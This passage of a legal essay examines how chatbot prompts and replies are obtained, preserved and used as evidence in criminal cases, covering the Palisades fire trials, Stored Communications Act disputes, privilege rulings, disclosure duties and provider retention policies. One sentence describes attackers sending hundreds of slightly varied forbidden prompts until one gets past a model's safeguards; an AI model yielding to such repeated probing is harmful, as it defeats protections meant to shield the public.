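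Haney replied that he had asked only about prompts and searches, and that burning one's own Bible was religious protest, not arson. Hwang excluded the evidence but told him to "tighten up your questioning", according to the Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*. She also barred him from arguing in closing that his client had no history of burning things. Arguing from what a log doesn't contain can be powerful, but it can mislead as easily as quoting selectively.

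On June 26, after 13 hours of deliberation, the jury deadlocked ten to two for acquittal. The use of the chats angered one juror and may have hurt the prosecution with her, but her main doubts were about the physical evidence. *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial* (Ding and Weber, 2026) reported that the missing Verizon records made it hard for her to believe that Rinderknecht had been alone on the hill. Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, later said he believed the jury had acted improperly and considered matters outside the evidence.

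Ding (2026) reported in *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* that for the retrial, prosecutors dropped the timber charge, narrowed the first charge to the January 1 fire, and made less of Rinderknecht's resentment of the rich. They concentrated on photographs of his parked car, phone data tracing his movements on the hill, and camera images showing when the fire began. They still used the cigarette question, as part of what they called an alibi. Haney told jurors to disregard the evidence of his client's character, such as his angry text messages, calling it "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act".

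The second jury reached guilty verdicts on November 20, 2026, its third day of deliberations. One juror told Ding that ten of the twelve had favoured guilt at the outset, and that he had started on the other side. The testimony that influenced him most was Rinderknecht's statement that he had been on the hill, had seen no fireworks and had smelled no fire.

Relying less on the diary-like chats may have helped prosecutors do better in the second trial, but that trial also had different jurors, different charges and a more tightly organized case about the origin of the fire. The prompt that prosecutors kept was also the one most closely tied to the night of the fire.

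Rinderknecht is due to be sentenced on March 17, 2027, and each count carries between five and 20 years in prison. Haney said that the defence would consider an appeal at the right time. An appeal might produce a ruling on the use of Rinderknecht's prompts, but it is less likely to settle much about the replies. Appeals courts generally overturn a trial judge's balancing of prejudice only for an abuse of discretion. Haney also won on the pictures, the replies he fought hardest to exclude, before the first trial.

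## Who can obtain the log, and whether the defence can

Adrian Pina was awaiting trial in San Diego County, charged with murdering his brother Samuel. His lawyers subpoenaed Snap and Meta for Samuel's Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram posts and messages, hoping to show that Samuel was violent. The companies refused. At a hearing in January 2024, the judge asked whether they would also have fought a police request, and their lawyers said they would have complied with a valid search warrant. The prosecutor did not oppose Pina's request, but she would not seek the records herself because the police had finished investigating and she was ready for trial (*Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County*, California Court of Appeal, 2024).

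No chatbot was involved, but a defendant who needs replies that only OpenAI still has could end up in the same position. The company will obey a warrant, but only the government can get one, and it may see no reason to do so.

### What the police can do

The police can have a log preserved before they have enough evidence for a warrant. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act, a provider that receives a request from a "governmental entity" must preserve the records it already holds while the officer seeks a court order. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the request is renewed, as OpenAI's policy also says. The officer doesn't need a judge's approval, and the user usually doesn't find out. If the user later deletes a chat, the provider still has the copy it set aside.

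Orin Kerr, a law professor who specializes in digital searches, argues that copying someone's account in this way is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so officers should need a good reason. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), because the requests had not stopped the defendant from using his accounts.

The officer must persuade a judge that the preserved log probably contains evidence of a crime before reading it. The judge normally hears only from the government, and can order the provider not to tell the user. Richard Kim, a former chief executive whom federal prosecutors in New York accuse of defrauding his company's investors, learned of a demand to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records early enough to object. On June 15, 2026, his lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to block the demand, saying it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would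 reveal his privileged communications with them. Schofield ordered OpenAI the same day not to respond until she had ruled, as the court reporter Matthew Russell Lee (2026) wrote in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*.

That headline calls the demand a subpoena, but Schofield's order refers to a warrant. The difference matters because people can often challenge a subpoena before anyone obeys it. Roth and Wexler cite a 2025 decision finding that courts had "uniformly rejected" customers' attempts to use privilege to block this kind of warrant in advance. Schofield denied Kim's challenge on June 22, though his delay of a week is still more than most users get.

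Once prosecutors have a log, the defence can usually get it from them. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires prosecutors, on request, to let the defence copy documents in their possession if the documents came from the defendant, are material to his defence or will be part of the prosecution's case. State rules vary. If police hold a phone containing the whole conversation, the defendant should be able to obtain the replies, even if the affidavit quotes only his prompts.

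A defendant may not receive the records in a usable form. Prosecutors gave Pina's lawyers more than 100,000 pages extracted from Samuel's phone, but the lawyers said they could not navigate them. After a court order let them examine the phone at a police station, they found data missing from the extraction, and the court ordered a new one. Volume is also a problem for the defence in the Florida State University case.

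### The defendant's own copy

A prosecutor could reply that a chatbot user doesn't need anyone's help to get the log, because he has his own copy. This is often true. A defendant on bail who never deleted his chats can open the app and show them to his lawyer, or ask OpenAI for an export.

A defendant in jail may find it harder to get the log from his own account. He can give his lawyer the password, preferably not over a jail telephone, since jails record most calls. But when the lawyer logs in, the service may send a code to the defendant's phone, which the police may be holding as evidence. The defence can ask for a copy of the phone's contents, but an app may store only some conversations on the phone and fetch the rest from the provider.

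He may also have lost access to his account. A provider may ban a user for what he typed, as OpenAI did with the alleged Tumbler Ridge attacker, so users under police investigation are more likely than most to have closed accounts. A banned user might still get a copy of the log through a privacy request. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union gives people a right to copies of their personal data, even after their accounts are closed, and that data would presumably include many of a chatbot's replies to them.

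A deleted chat is the hardest case. People delete chats for privacy or tidiness, often long before they know anyone suspects them, but a judge may still have little sympathy for a defendant who deleted the conversation he now says would clear him. The police can send a preservation request months before an arrest, whereas the defence lawyer usually starts work after it. The provider could therefore hold a preserved copy of a chat that the user can no longer see. If the police never return with a warrant, the provider may delete that copy when the request expires, without the defence learning that it existed.

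The defence lawyer can write to OpenAI too, but section 2703(f) obliges the company to act only on a request from a governmental entity. A county public defender might try to argue that her office is one, but a private lawyer could not and would need a court order. The Act restricts what a provider may disclose, not what it may keep, so a judge could order OpenAI to preserve a log while the parties argue about who may read it.

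A defendant who has his own copy of the log may still want the provider's. An exported text file is easy to edit, so prosecutors could question a reply that helps his case but appears only in his version. Producing his copy can also hurt him, because it comes close to proving that he used the account. If his defence is that his roommate typed the prompts, his lawyer might prefer not to produce it.

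### Why providers refuse private requests

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act (1986) forbids the services it covers from disclosing the contents of users' communications. The listed exceptions include disclosure under a warrant or with a user's consent, but they don't include subpoenas from criminal defendants or parties to civil suits. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) cites several decisions in which courts refused to enforce civil subpoenas for this reason. The highest court in Washington, DC, applied the same reasoning to a criminal defendant's subpoena in *Facebook v. Wint* (2019).

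Snap and Meta told the California Supreme Court that "every court to ever address the question" had read the Stored Communications Act as barring providers from disclosing communications in response to a defence subpoena, according to MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025). The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argues in *Snap v. Pina* (2025) that the Act "does not impliedly create an unqualified evidentiary privilege". Its argument relies on the general principle that courts are entitled to evidence unless the law clearly withholds it, and Congress never mentioned defence subpoenas. But section 2702 forbids disclosure "to any person or entity", and its exceptions are so specific that it's hard to believe Congress meant to leave another one unstated. The companies therefore seem to have the stronger argument on the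 text, although the defence lawyers seem to have the stronger one on fairness.

California's courts have looked for ways round the problem. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court ruled on two defendants' request for posts by a homicide victim and a prosecution witness. It held that users who make a post public consent to its disclosure, according to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The same reasoning would probably cover a chatbot conversation that someone had posted online, but very few incriminating conversations are public.

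Two years later, in *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*, the court considered another defendant's subpoena to Facebook. In an opinion by Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, it sent the dispute back to the trial judge, who had not examined the defendant's reasons for the subpoena closely enough. The court did not decide whether the Act covers a company that uses its customers' data for its own business.

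In Pina's case, the Court of Appeal held in July 2024 that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use their customers' information for their own purposes. The companies would have to hand over Samuel's messages to the trial judge, who would read them in private and give Pina's lawyers whatever was relevant.

A California defendant must also show good cause if the company objects. The judge considers whether he has a plausible reason for wanting the material, has described it narrowly and could get it elsewhere, and whether disclosure would invade someone's privacy. The timing of the request, any delay to the trial and the burden on the company also count. A defendant should do well on this test if he wants the replies to five prompts that prosecutors have quoted, but not if he asks for all of a witness's chats in the hope of finding something embarrassing.

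The Wikimedia Foundation and several digital rights groups oppose the decision, Yamada reports in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*. Almost every large online service has some business use for its customers' data. The groups fear that if such use removes the Act's protection, foreign governments could also demand the messages of journalists and activists without going through the usual legal channels.

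The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision in September 2024, and the parties finished their main written arguments in January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The case was still on the court's list of undecided criminal issues on July 31, 2026 (California Supreme Court, 2026). While review is pending, the state's trial judges don't have to follow the Court of Appeal's decision.

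### Whether the Act covers a chatbot

The Act protects two types of service. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages, and a remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. Colorado Lawyer says a chatbot may well be both, but found no reported decision on whether the Act covers a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot.

A lawyer seeking the log could argue that the Act protects messages a company carries for other people, whereas a ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI's own system. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that JetBlue did not become a communication service merely because customers sent it information through its website. OpenAI may be more like the airline than an email company. The Act also allows disclosure with the consent of a message's intended recipient, so if OpenAI is the recipient of the prompts, it could consent itself.

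But much of the text favours protection. The rule for remote computing services covers both what a customer sends and what is "created by means of computer processing" of what he sent. That phrase fits a chatbot's reply well, though Congress was presumably thinking of businesses that sent their payroll to another company's mainframe. A user who uploads a lease and asks what it means is likewise asking a company to process his data.

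The same rule may not cover many chatbots, because it applies only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it for the customer and is not allowed to access it to provide other services. The Court of Appeal relied on this kind of limit in Pina's case. OpenAI scans conversations for danger, and many providers train their models on them, so the ruling, if it stands, could well apply to those companies too. A user who had opted out of training, or a business whose contract forbids it, would have a somewhat better claim to protection.

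Persuading a court that the Act doesn't cover chatbots might hurt a defendant, because the Act also bars a provider from volunteering a user's messages to the police when no exception applies. Without it, he would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment and the company's own promises.

*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give news organizations a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright dispute, far more than any defendant is likely to seek. The news organizations had asked for the replies as well as the prompts. But OpenAI was a party to that case and the logs had no names attached, so the orders are a poor guide to whether a defendant could obtain one named person's conversations.

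### What consent solves

Most defendants will want their own conversations, which puts them in a much better position than Pina. The Act lets a provider disclose a message with the consent of its sender or intended recipient. The user sent the prompts and received the replies, so his consent should cover both.

Courts disagree about whether a provider must hand over a user's communications once the user consents. The Stored Communications Act says that a provider "may" disclose them with consent. In a 2012 case about a dead woman's Facebook account, a federal judge in California held that this permits disclosure but does not require it. But in *Negro v. Superior Court* (2014), a California appeals court held that once a user had expressly consented, the Act no longer excused Google from obeying a subpoena. The second reading makes more sense, because the Act exists to protect the user's privacy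 and a user who consents has given that up.

Even then, a defendant needs a valid subpoena. Under *United States v. Nixon* (1974), federal courts generally require him to show that the material is relevant and admissible, and that his request is specific. If he can't remember what the chatbot told him, he may struggle to show that its reply is admissible. Giving the dates and the prompts would help, especially if a prompt plainly refers to an earlier reply.

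Consent doesn't help the defence get someone else's log. Suppose a witness had asked a chatbot to help her make a story more convincing before she spoke to the police. The defence would want the replies, but she has no reason to agree to their release. In civil suits, judges can order a party to retrieve messages or consent to their release, as they did in two cases that Colorado Lawyer describes, *Flagg v. City of Detroit* and *Al Noaimi v. Zaid*, but a witness in a criminal trial is not a party. The defence could subpoena her instead of the provider, but she might have deleted the chat or refuse to hand it over because it would incriminate her.

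The Act lets a provider give records that don't reveal the contents of a message to anyone except the government, so the defence could probably subpoena some of the records behind a reply, such as the login times and the model version. A moderation flag is harder to classify, because a label such as "violence" reveals something about what the user wrote. The company might also refuse to produce its system prompt, but it would more likely argue that the prompt is a trade secret than a private communication.

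### When privilege protects the conversation

So far the defendant has wanted the log and had trouble obtaining it, but Bradley Heppner wanted to keep his AI records from prosecutors. He had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of a fraud investigation when he used Claude to write reports about his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home in November 2025. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the government agreed not to read the documents until the judge had ruled.

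Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, its users could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on their data and disclose it to third parties. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, which Claude says it does not give, though Rakoff thought this was perhaps a closer question. Rakoff also rejected the separate protection for trial preparation, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents he made with Claude, and the documents did not reflect their strategy when he made them. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent.

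Rakoff treated the prompts and replies alike. He noted that Anthropic collected both, and he held that Heppner could not make Claude's outputs privileged by later giving them to his lawyers. He considered the prompts separately only when he discussed information that Heppner had learned from his lawyers and then typed into Claude. Rakoff wrote that Heppner had given up any privilege in that information by typing it in.

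Roth and Wexler think Rakoff applied the wrong test. Privilege can cover a conversation with someone who is not a lawyer if it was necessary for getting legal help, and it doesn't matter whether the lawyer or the client brought that person in. A client who brings his own interpreter to a meeting with his lawyer doesn't lose the privilege. Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner might still have lost, since he may not have needed Claude to get legal help.

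They also point to Rule 16, under which the prosecution can't use discovery requests to obtain documents "made by the defendant" for his defence. Rakoff held that the rule didn't apply because agents had seized the documents under a warrant. A prosecutor could also argue that the rule doesn't cover Claude's replies because Heppner made only the prompts, but disclosing the replies would largely reveal the prompts.

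In the Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Patti protected both sides of the conversation because the user had no lawyer and was doing the work a lawyer would have done. Patti also regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so the user's sharing her preparations with it was not like showing them to an opponent.

Later decisions about people without lawyers have mostly followed Patti. In March 2026 a federal court in Colorado said in *Morgan v. V2X* that such a person's exchanges with AI were protected. Roth and Wexler caution that the other side had asked only which program he used, so the court arguably didn't need to decide whether the exchanges were protected. In June, Justice Rhonda Fischer of Nassau County, New York, blocked a company's subpoena to OpenAI. The company had sued a former president of the company and wanted the prompts, uploads and outputs he had used in defending himself.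 It plans to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

Fischer distinguished *Heppner* on the ground that it was a criminal case. The fact that Heppner had lawyers would have been a more convincing ground. A person facing prison needs to prepare in private at least as much as a person sued for breach of contract, and Roth and Wexler note that the federal rule for a criminal defendant's own documents has fewer exceptions than the civil rule.

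Kim's lawyers said he had used ChatGPT in connection with his communications with them, which makes his claim somewhat like Heppner's. After Schofield's order, privilege could not stop OpenAI from delivering the log, but it could still limit what the prosecutors may read. In other cases, courts have appointed an outsider to sort the seized material, or have allowed government lawyers who are not working on the prosecution to remove the privileged parts.

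If a defendant offers one reassuring reply from a protected conversation, a judge may order him to disclose other parts on the same subject. Lawyers who test a chatbot run a similar risk. In two copyright cases that Colorado Lawyer discusses, *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, judges protected the lawyers' unused prompts, but not those they had relied on in their complaints. A defence lawyer who reran her client's conversation many times could probably keep the results private until she used some of them in court.

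### The duty to hand over favourable evidence

If a reply helps the defendant, the prosecution may have a constitutional duty to disclose it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the outcome. The inclusion of punishment matters here because a chatbot's encouraging reply may help the defendant only at sentencing.

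Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), a prosecutor must also find out what favourable evidence the police have. If a detective reads an exculpatory reply on a suspect's phone and leaves it out of his report, the prosecutor is still responsible for disclosing it. But holding records or answering a warrant doesn't make OpenAI part of the prosecution, and courts don't generally read *Brady* as requiring prosecutors to gather evidence from private companies. Pina's prosecutor could therefore decline to ask for Samuel's messages, and a prosecutor whose narrow warrant produced only the user's prompts could decline to go back for the replies.

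The Tampa case may be a partial exception, because prosecutors there are also investigating OpenAI. If the company gives them records that help Abugharbieh, his lawyers can argue that the prosecution now has those records and must disclose them. An investigation of the company could give a defendant evidence that he could not easily have subpoenaed.

Many defendants plead guilty before reaching that stage. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that, before a guilty plea, prosecutors need not disclose material for attacking witnesses' credibility. Lower courts disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose evidence that the defendant is innocent. A user who pleads guilty soon after his arrest may never learn what the uncollected part of the log contained.

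### When the evidence is gone

The Constitution protects defendants much less when evidence is lost than when it is withheld. *California v. Trombetta* (1984) concerned drivers whose breath samples the police had tested but not kept. The Supreme Court held that the police must preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before they destroyed it and the defendant could not reasonably obtain comparable evidence.

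*Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) added that when evidence is only potentially useful, the defendant must show that the police acted in bad faith. The police in that case had failed to refrigerate a child victim's clothing, so laboratories could not test it properly. The Court upheld Larry Youngblood's conviction, but in 2000 a newer DNA test on the remaining evidence proved him innocent.

Suppose an officer photographs a suspect's prompts, scrolls past the replies and returns the phone, and the chat later disappears. If the officer had read a reply that plainly supported the suspect's account, a claim under *Trombetta* would at least be arguable. If he hadn't read it, nobody can say whether it was helpful, and the defence would have to prove bad faith. The claim is weaker still if OpenAI deleted the only copy on its normal schedule, because the government didn't destroy anything. Courts are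 also reluctant to treat a failure to collect evidence, such as not sending a preservation request, as destruction.

Some states are more generous to defendants. In *State v. Ferguson* (1999), Tennessee's Supreme Court rejected the bad-faith requirement. Courts there consider how negligent the authorities were, how important the lost evidence was and how strong the rest of the case is. This could help a defendant such as Darron Lee if the police had lost part of his log, but he would first have to show that they had a duty to preserve it.

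### The broader duty in England and Wales

The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires English police to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards the suspect or away from him. They must keep material that may be relevant and list what the prosecution doesn't plan to use. Prosecutors must then disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. If the defendant goes to prison, the police must normally keep the material at least until his release.

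An officer who finds a prompt that clearly responds to an earlier reply from the model would struggle to explain why reading that reply was not a reasonable line of inquiry. The duty to pursue such lines doesn't require the police to read every message on a phone, and they don't always fulfil it. In 2017 the rape trial of Liam Allan, a student, collapsed after his barrister received the complainant's phone messages, which the police had held all along.

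The English code also covers material that someone else holds. If the police have reason to think that a company has relevant records but don't collect them, they should tell the company about the investigation and invite it to keep the records in case anyone asks for them. This procedure would suit a chatbot's replies well. Since 2022, an agreement with the United States has let British investigators of serious crimes send court orders directly to American providers. Defence lawyers can't apply for these orders, and an English witness summons is hard to enforce against a company in San Francisco, so they usually have to persuade the police to request the records.

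The company can decline the invitation to keep its records. If the replies are lost, an English judge will seldom stop the trial. Under the High Court's decision in *Ebrahim* (2001), the defence must generally show either that the police breached their duty and a fair trial is no longer possible, or that the authorities behaved very badly. Otherwise the trial goes ahead, and the defence can tell the jury what is missing.

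## How long replies are kept, and whether they should be kept longer

A preservation request saves only what the provider still has when the request arrives. That usually depends on the provider's ordinary retention schedule and the settings the user chose, often months before anyone expected a trial.

### What four companies keep

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation for as long as the user leaves it in their account. When the user deletes it, it disappears from their screen at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists two exceptions: the company may already have removed anything linking the chat to the account, or it may have to keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons.

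Anthropic handles ordinary and deleted Claude chats in much the same way, but it also publishes how long it keeps chats that its software flags for breaking its rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it may keep the prompts and replies for two years and the scores its software gave them for seven. So for up to five years, Anthropic could show that its software had rated a conversation as dangerous, but nobody could read Claude's replies.

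Google deletes conversations with its chatbot, Gemini, after 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that human reviewers read some of the chats, and that Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes his history. But Google detaches a chat from the account before sending it to outside reviewers. Google could therefore still have a reply that would help a defendant, with no one able to find it under his name.

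| Service | Ordinary chats | Chats the user deletes | Temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security requires it, with no fixed limit |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Gemini | 18 months by default | Gone, apart from reviewed copies | 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them |
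| Replika | Text 24 months, pictures and voice 12 | Profile and memories up to 60 days after the account closes | None listed | Longer if a dispute is pending or likely |

Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle, first exchanged messages with Replika 22 months before the judge sentenced him in October 2023. Under Replika's current *Privacy Policy*, the company would have deleted those messages about two months after the sentence, unless it had foreseen a dispute. Copies on a phone or in a police file would have lasted longer, but a court hearing a late appeal could not have checked them against the company's copies.

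Business customers can often decide how long replies are kept. Administrators set the retention period for ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's listing on Slack gives a minimum of 90 days for workspaces. Anthropic normally deletes prompts and replies after 30 days when software developers use Claude through its programming interface, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements. OpenAI says it never stores prompts or replies under its version.

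The company that made the model may have no record of a conversation even if another company has the whole log. Replika, for instance, sends messages to outside AI companies to generate its replies, and its contracts require those companies to delete the data promptly. Police or defence lawyers who asked only the model's maker could wrongly conclude that no record existed.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies for 30 days whenever a customer uses one of its most capable models, even if the customer previously had a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one works. A court would need the same series of attempts to judge how hard a user had pushed a chatbot. But Anthropic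 made the change for safety, and 30 days is too short for most criminal cases.

All four companies apply the same periods to prompts and replies. Anthropic refers to "inputs and outputs", and Replika to messages that the user sends and receives. So if a case file contains the prompts but not the replies, the retention schedule is probably not the reason. Keeping replies longer would also, in practice, mean keeping whole conversations longer. Files are a partial exception, because ChatGPT can save them separately and deleting a chat doesn't delete them. A picture that ChatGPT made might therefore remain after the conversation that explains it has been deleted.

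### One exchange under different settings

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about sedatives on March 1 and receives a warning. He deletes the chat on March 20 and drugs someone on April 5. The police arrest him on May 1 and send OpenAI a preservation request on May 4.

OpenAI should have removed the chat by April 19, 15 days before the request. If he had used a temporary chat, the reply could have been gone by March 31, before the crime. If he had never deleted the chat, OpenAI would still have all of it. With Claude, the deleted chat could have survived until May if Anthropic's software had flagged it. Gemini's ordinary setting would have kept an undeleted chat until September of the following year, but its temporary setting only until March 4. If he had used an app built on a zero-retention service, the model's maker would never have stored the reply, and it would survive only if the app's own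 company had kept it.

If the police suspect him on April 6 instead, OpenAI may still have the deleted chat, because deletion can take up to 30 days, and a request that day would save it. OpenAI tells users that neither the app nor its support staff can restore a deleted chat, even while the company may still hold a copy, so the man could not recover it himself. If ChatGPT had told him the dose was harmless, he would need that reply for his defense, and his lawyer would have to get a court order within days.

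Real investigations vary a lot in speed. In Tampa, prosecutors had Hisham Abugharbieh's prompts within about two weeks after he typed them, so OpenAI might well still have had the exchanges even if he had deleted them. Jonathan Rinderknecht asked for a dystopian painting almost six months before the Palisades fire and 15 months before his indictment. If he had used a temporary chat, that exchange would probably have been gone by mid-August 2024. Extending the 30 days to 90 would save the reply about sedatives, but in a case like Rinderknecht's, replies would have to be kept for more than a year.

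### The order to keep everything

The main test of keeping every reply has come from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. ChatGPT's replies were therefore evidence of the alleged infringement, and in January 2025 the Times and other publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting many of them.

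Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. But at a hearing the same month, she described a user who had found a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete his chats. She asked whether the company could set such chats aside or remove the names. By May it had not committed to either. In her *Order* of May 13, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

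Two days later, OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that the deleted chats were unlikely to add anything to the tens of billions it still had, and that the burden was out of proportion to the case. Wang (2025) refused in a second *Order*, because the publishers planned to study a sample of chats, and the sample would be misleading if people had deleted the ones that might get them into trouble. She invited OpenAI to show that the deleted chats were no different from the rest. On June 26, Judge Sidney Stein left her order in place, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats to hide infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

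The same inference is at least as plausible for crime. But it doesn't show how many deletions have a guilty motive, and people also delete chats about illness, money or other people's secrets.

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users. The order covered people with free and paid personal accounts, small teams and most developers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or customers with zero-retention agreements, so large companies' chats could still be deleted on schedule.

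Users also objected. Aidan Hunt, who had used ChatGPT for sensitive matters, asked to join the case and argued that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang refused, saying that a private company keeping data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. She had a point about who could read the chats, since OpenAI secured them and gave access only to a small legal and security team. But Hunt objected partly to the copies existing at all, and restricting access does not fully answer that.

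OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end the general duty to preserve chats. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume ordinary deletion from September 26. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated with nearly 90 website domains named by the publishers. After OpenAI had preserved almost every consumer's deleted chats for four and a half months, the publishers settled for a hold on particular accounts, which is much closer to what police do in a criminal investigation.

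OpenAI says it can use the stored chats only to meet legal obligations, and a search warrant seems to create one. An American who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 may therefore be unable to see it while OpenAI still holds a copy that the police could demand as evidence.

OpenAI then wanted to give the publishers only the conversations that involved their work, out of a sample of 20 million. In January, National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reported that the court had made the company produce the whole sample. In March, Wang ordered it to produce a further 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied text, and postponed deciding whether to punish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

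On July 9, the publishers asked again for sanctions, which ABC News (2026) described as an escalation in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, and that deletions continued after Wang's order. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it had no tool for searching its logs, and that its own witness later contradicted this. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. As of November 2, the court had still not ruled on the main copyright questions, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

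Within days of the order, OpenAI told Wang that it was taking what steps it could to comply despite engineering difficulties, so a large provider can apparently stop deleting chats at short notice. The episode is much weaker evidence that doing so is worthwhile, because nobody has shown that the extra copies helped to convict or clear anyone. The publishers also needed a fair sample of everyone's chats, whereas a criminal court needs one person's. The dispute over searching suggests that the parties may be unable to find a reply even when the provider has kept it.

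### Duties to keep and duties to delete

Wang could give her order because OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit. In American civil cases, anyone who reasonably expects to be in a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and *Prompts and Production* (Spencer Fane, 2026) applies that duty to prompts, replies and usage logs. A company may breach it simply by leaving a chatbot's automatic deletion switched on. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can then act to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable, only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

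The English civil case *Cork v Smith* shows why a party may be glad to have kept a chatbot's replies. A law firm had sent the court a letter quoting a statutory provision that did not exist in that form, and it produced its lawyer's chat transcripts. According to Blakes' *Prompts and Production* (2026), the chatbot had invented the wording but had also told the lawyer to "verify the wording" in the statute itself. The transcripts showed the source of the mistake but also made the lawyer look more careless. The judge nevertheless praised the firm's candour and referred the matter to the regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings.

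In a prosecution, the provider is usually not a party and has no duty to the defendant to preserve chats. A user who deletes his own chats to obstruct a federal investigation may commit a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1519, but OpenAI can delete the same chats on its normal schedule without breaking any rule.

European law favours deletion. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Article 17 lets people have their data erased in many situations. One exception covers data that a company must keep under EU or member-state law, so an order from a New York court does not qualify. Another covers data needed for legal claims. OpenAI could have tried to rely on the second exception during the Times case, but it is hard to see why the publishers' claims required every European's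 deleted chats. Excluding European chats from the final agreement removed much of the problem.

Article 18 of the GDPR could also help a defendant, because it lets a person ask a company to keep data that the company no longer needs but that he needs for a legal claim or defence. A German user accused of a crime could invoke this right during the 30 days after deleting a chat. American defendants have no obvious equivalent.

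Courts would probably strike down a European law that made providers keep everyone's chats. In 2006 the EU required member states to make telephone and internet companies store records of who had contacted whom for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck that law down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), partly because it covered people with no connection to serious crime, even though the records did not contain what people had said. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the same court accepted that authorities investigating serious crime could order companies to preserve particular data quickly.

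The EU's AI Act requires logs mostly for high-risk AI systems, which must be able to record events automatically under Article 12. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organization using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, grading exams and assessing evidence for the police. A general chatbot that answers a question about sedatives isn't ordinarily high-risk. Even for a high-risk system, the required logs cover events that help to detect risks and monitor the system, which may be much less than the full text of each reply.

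These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

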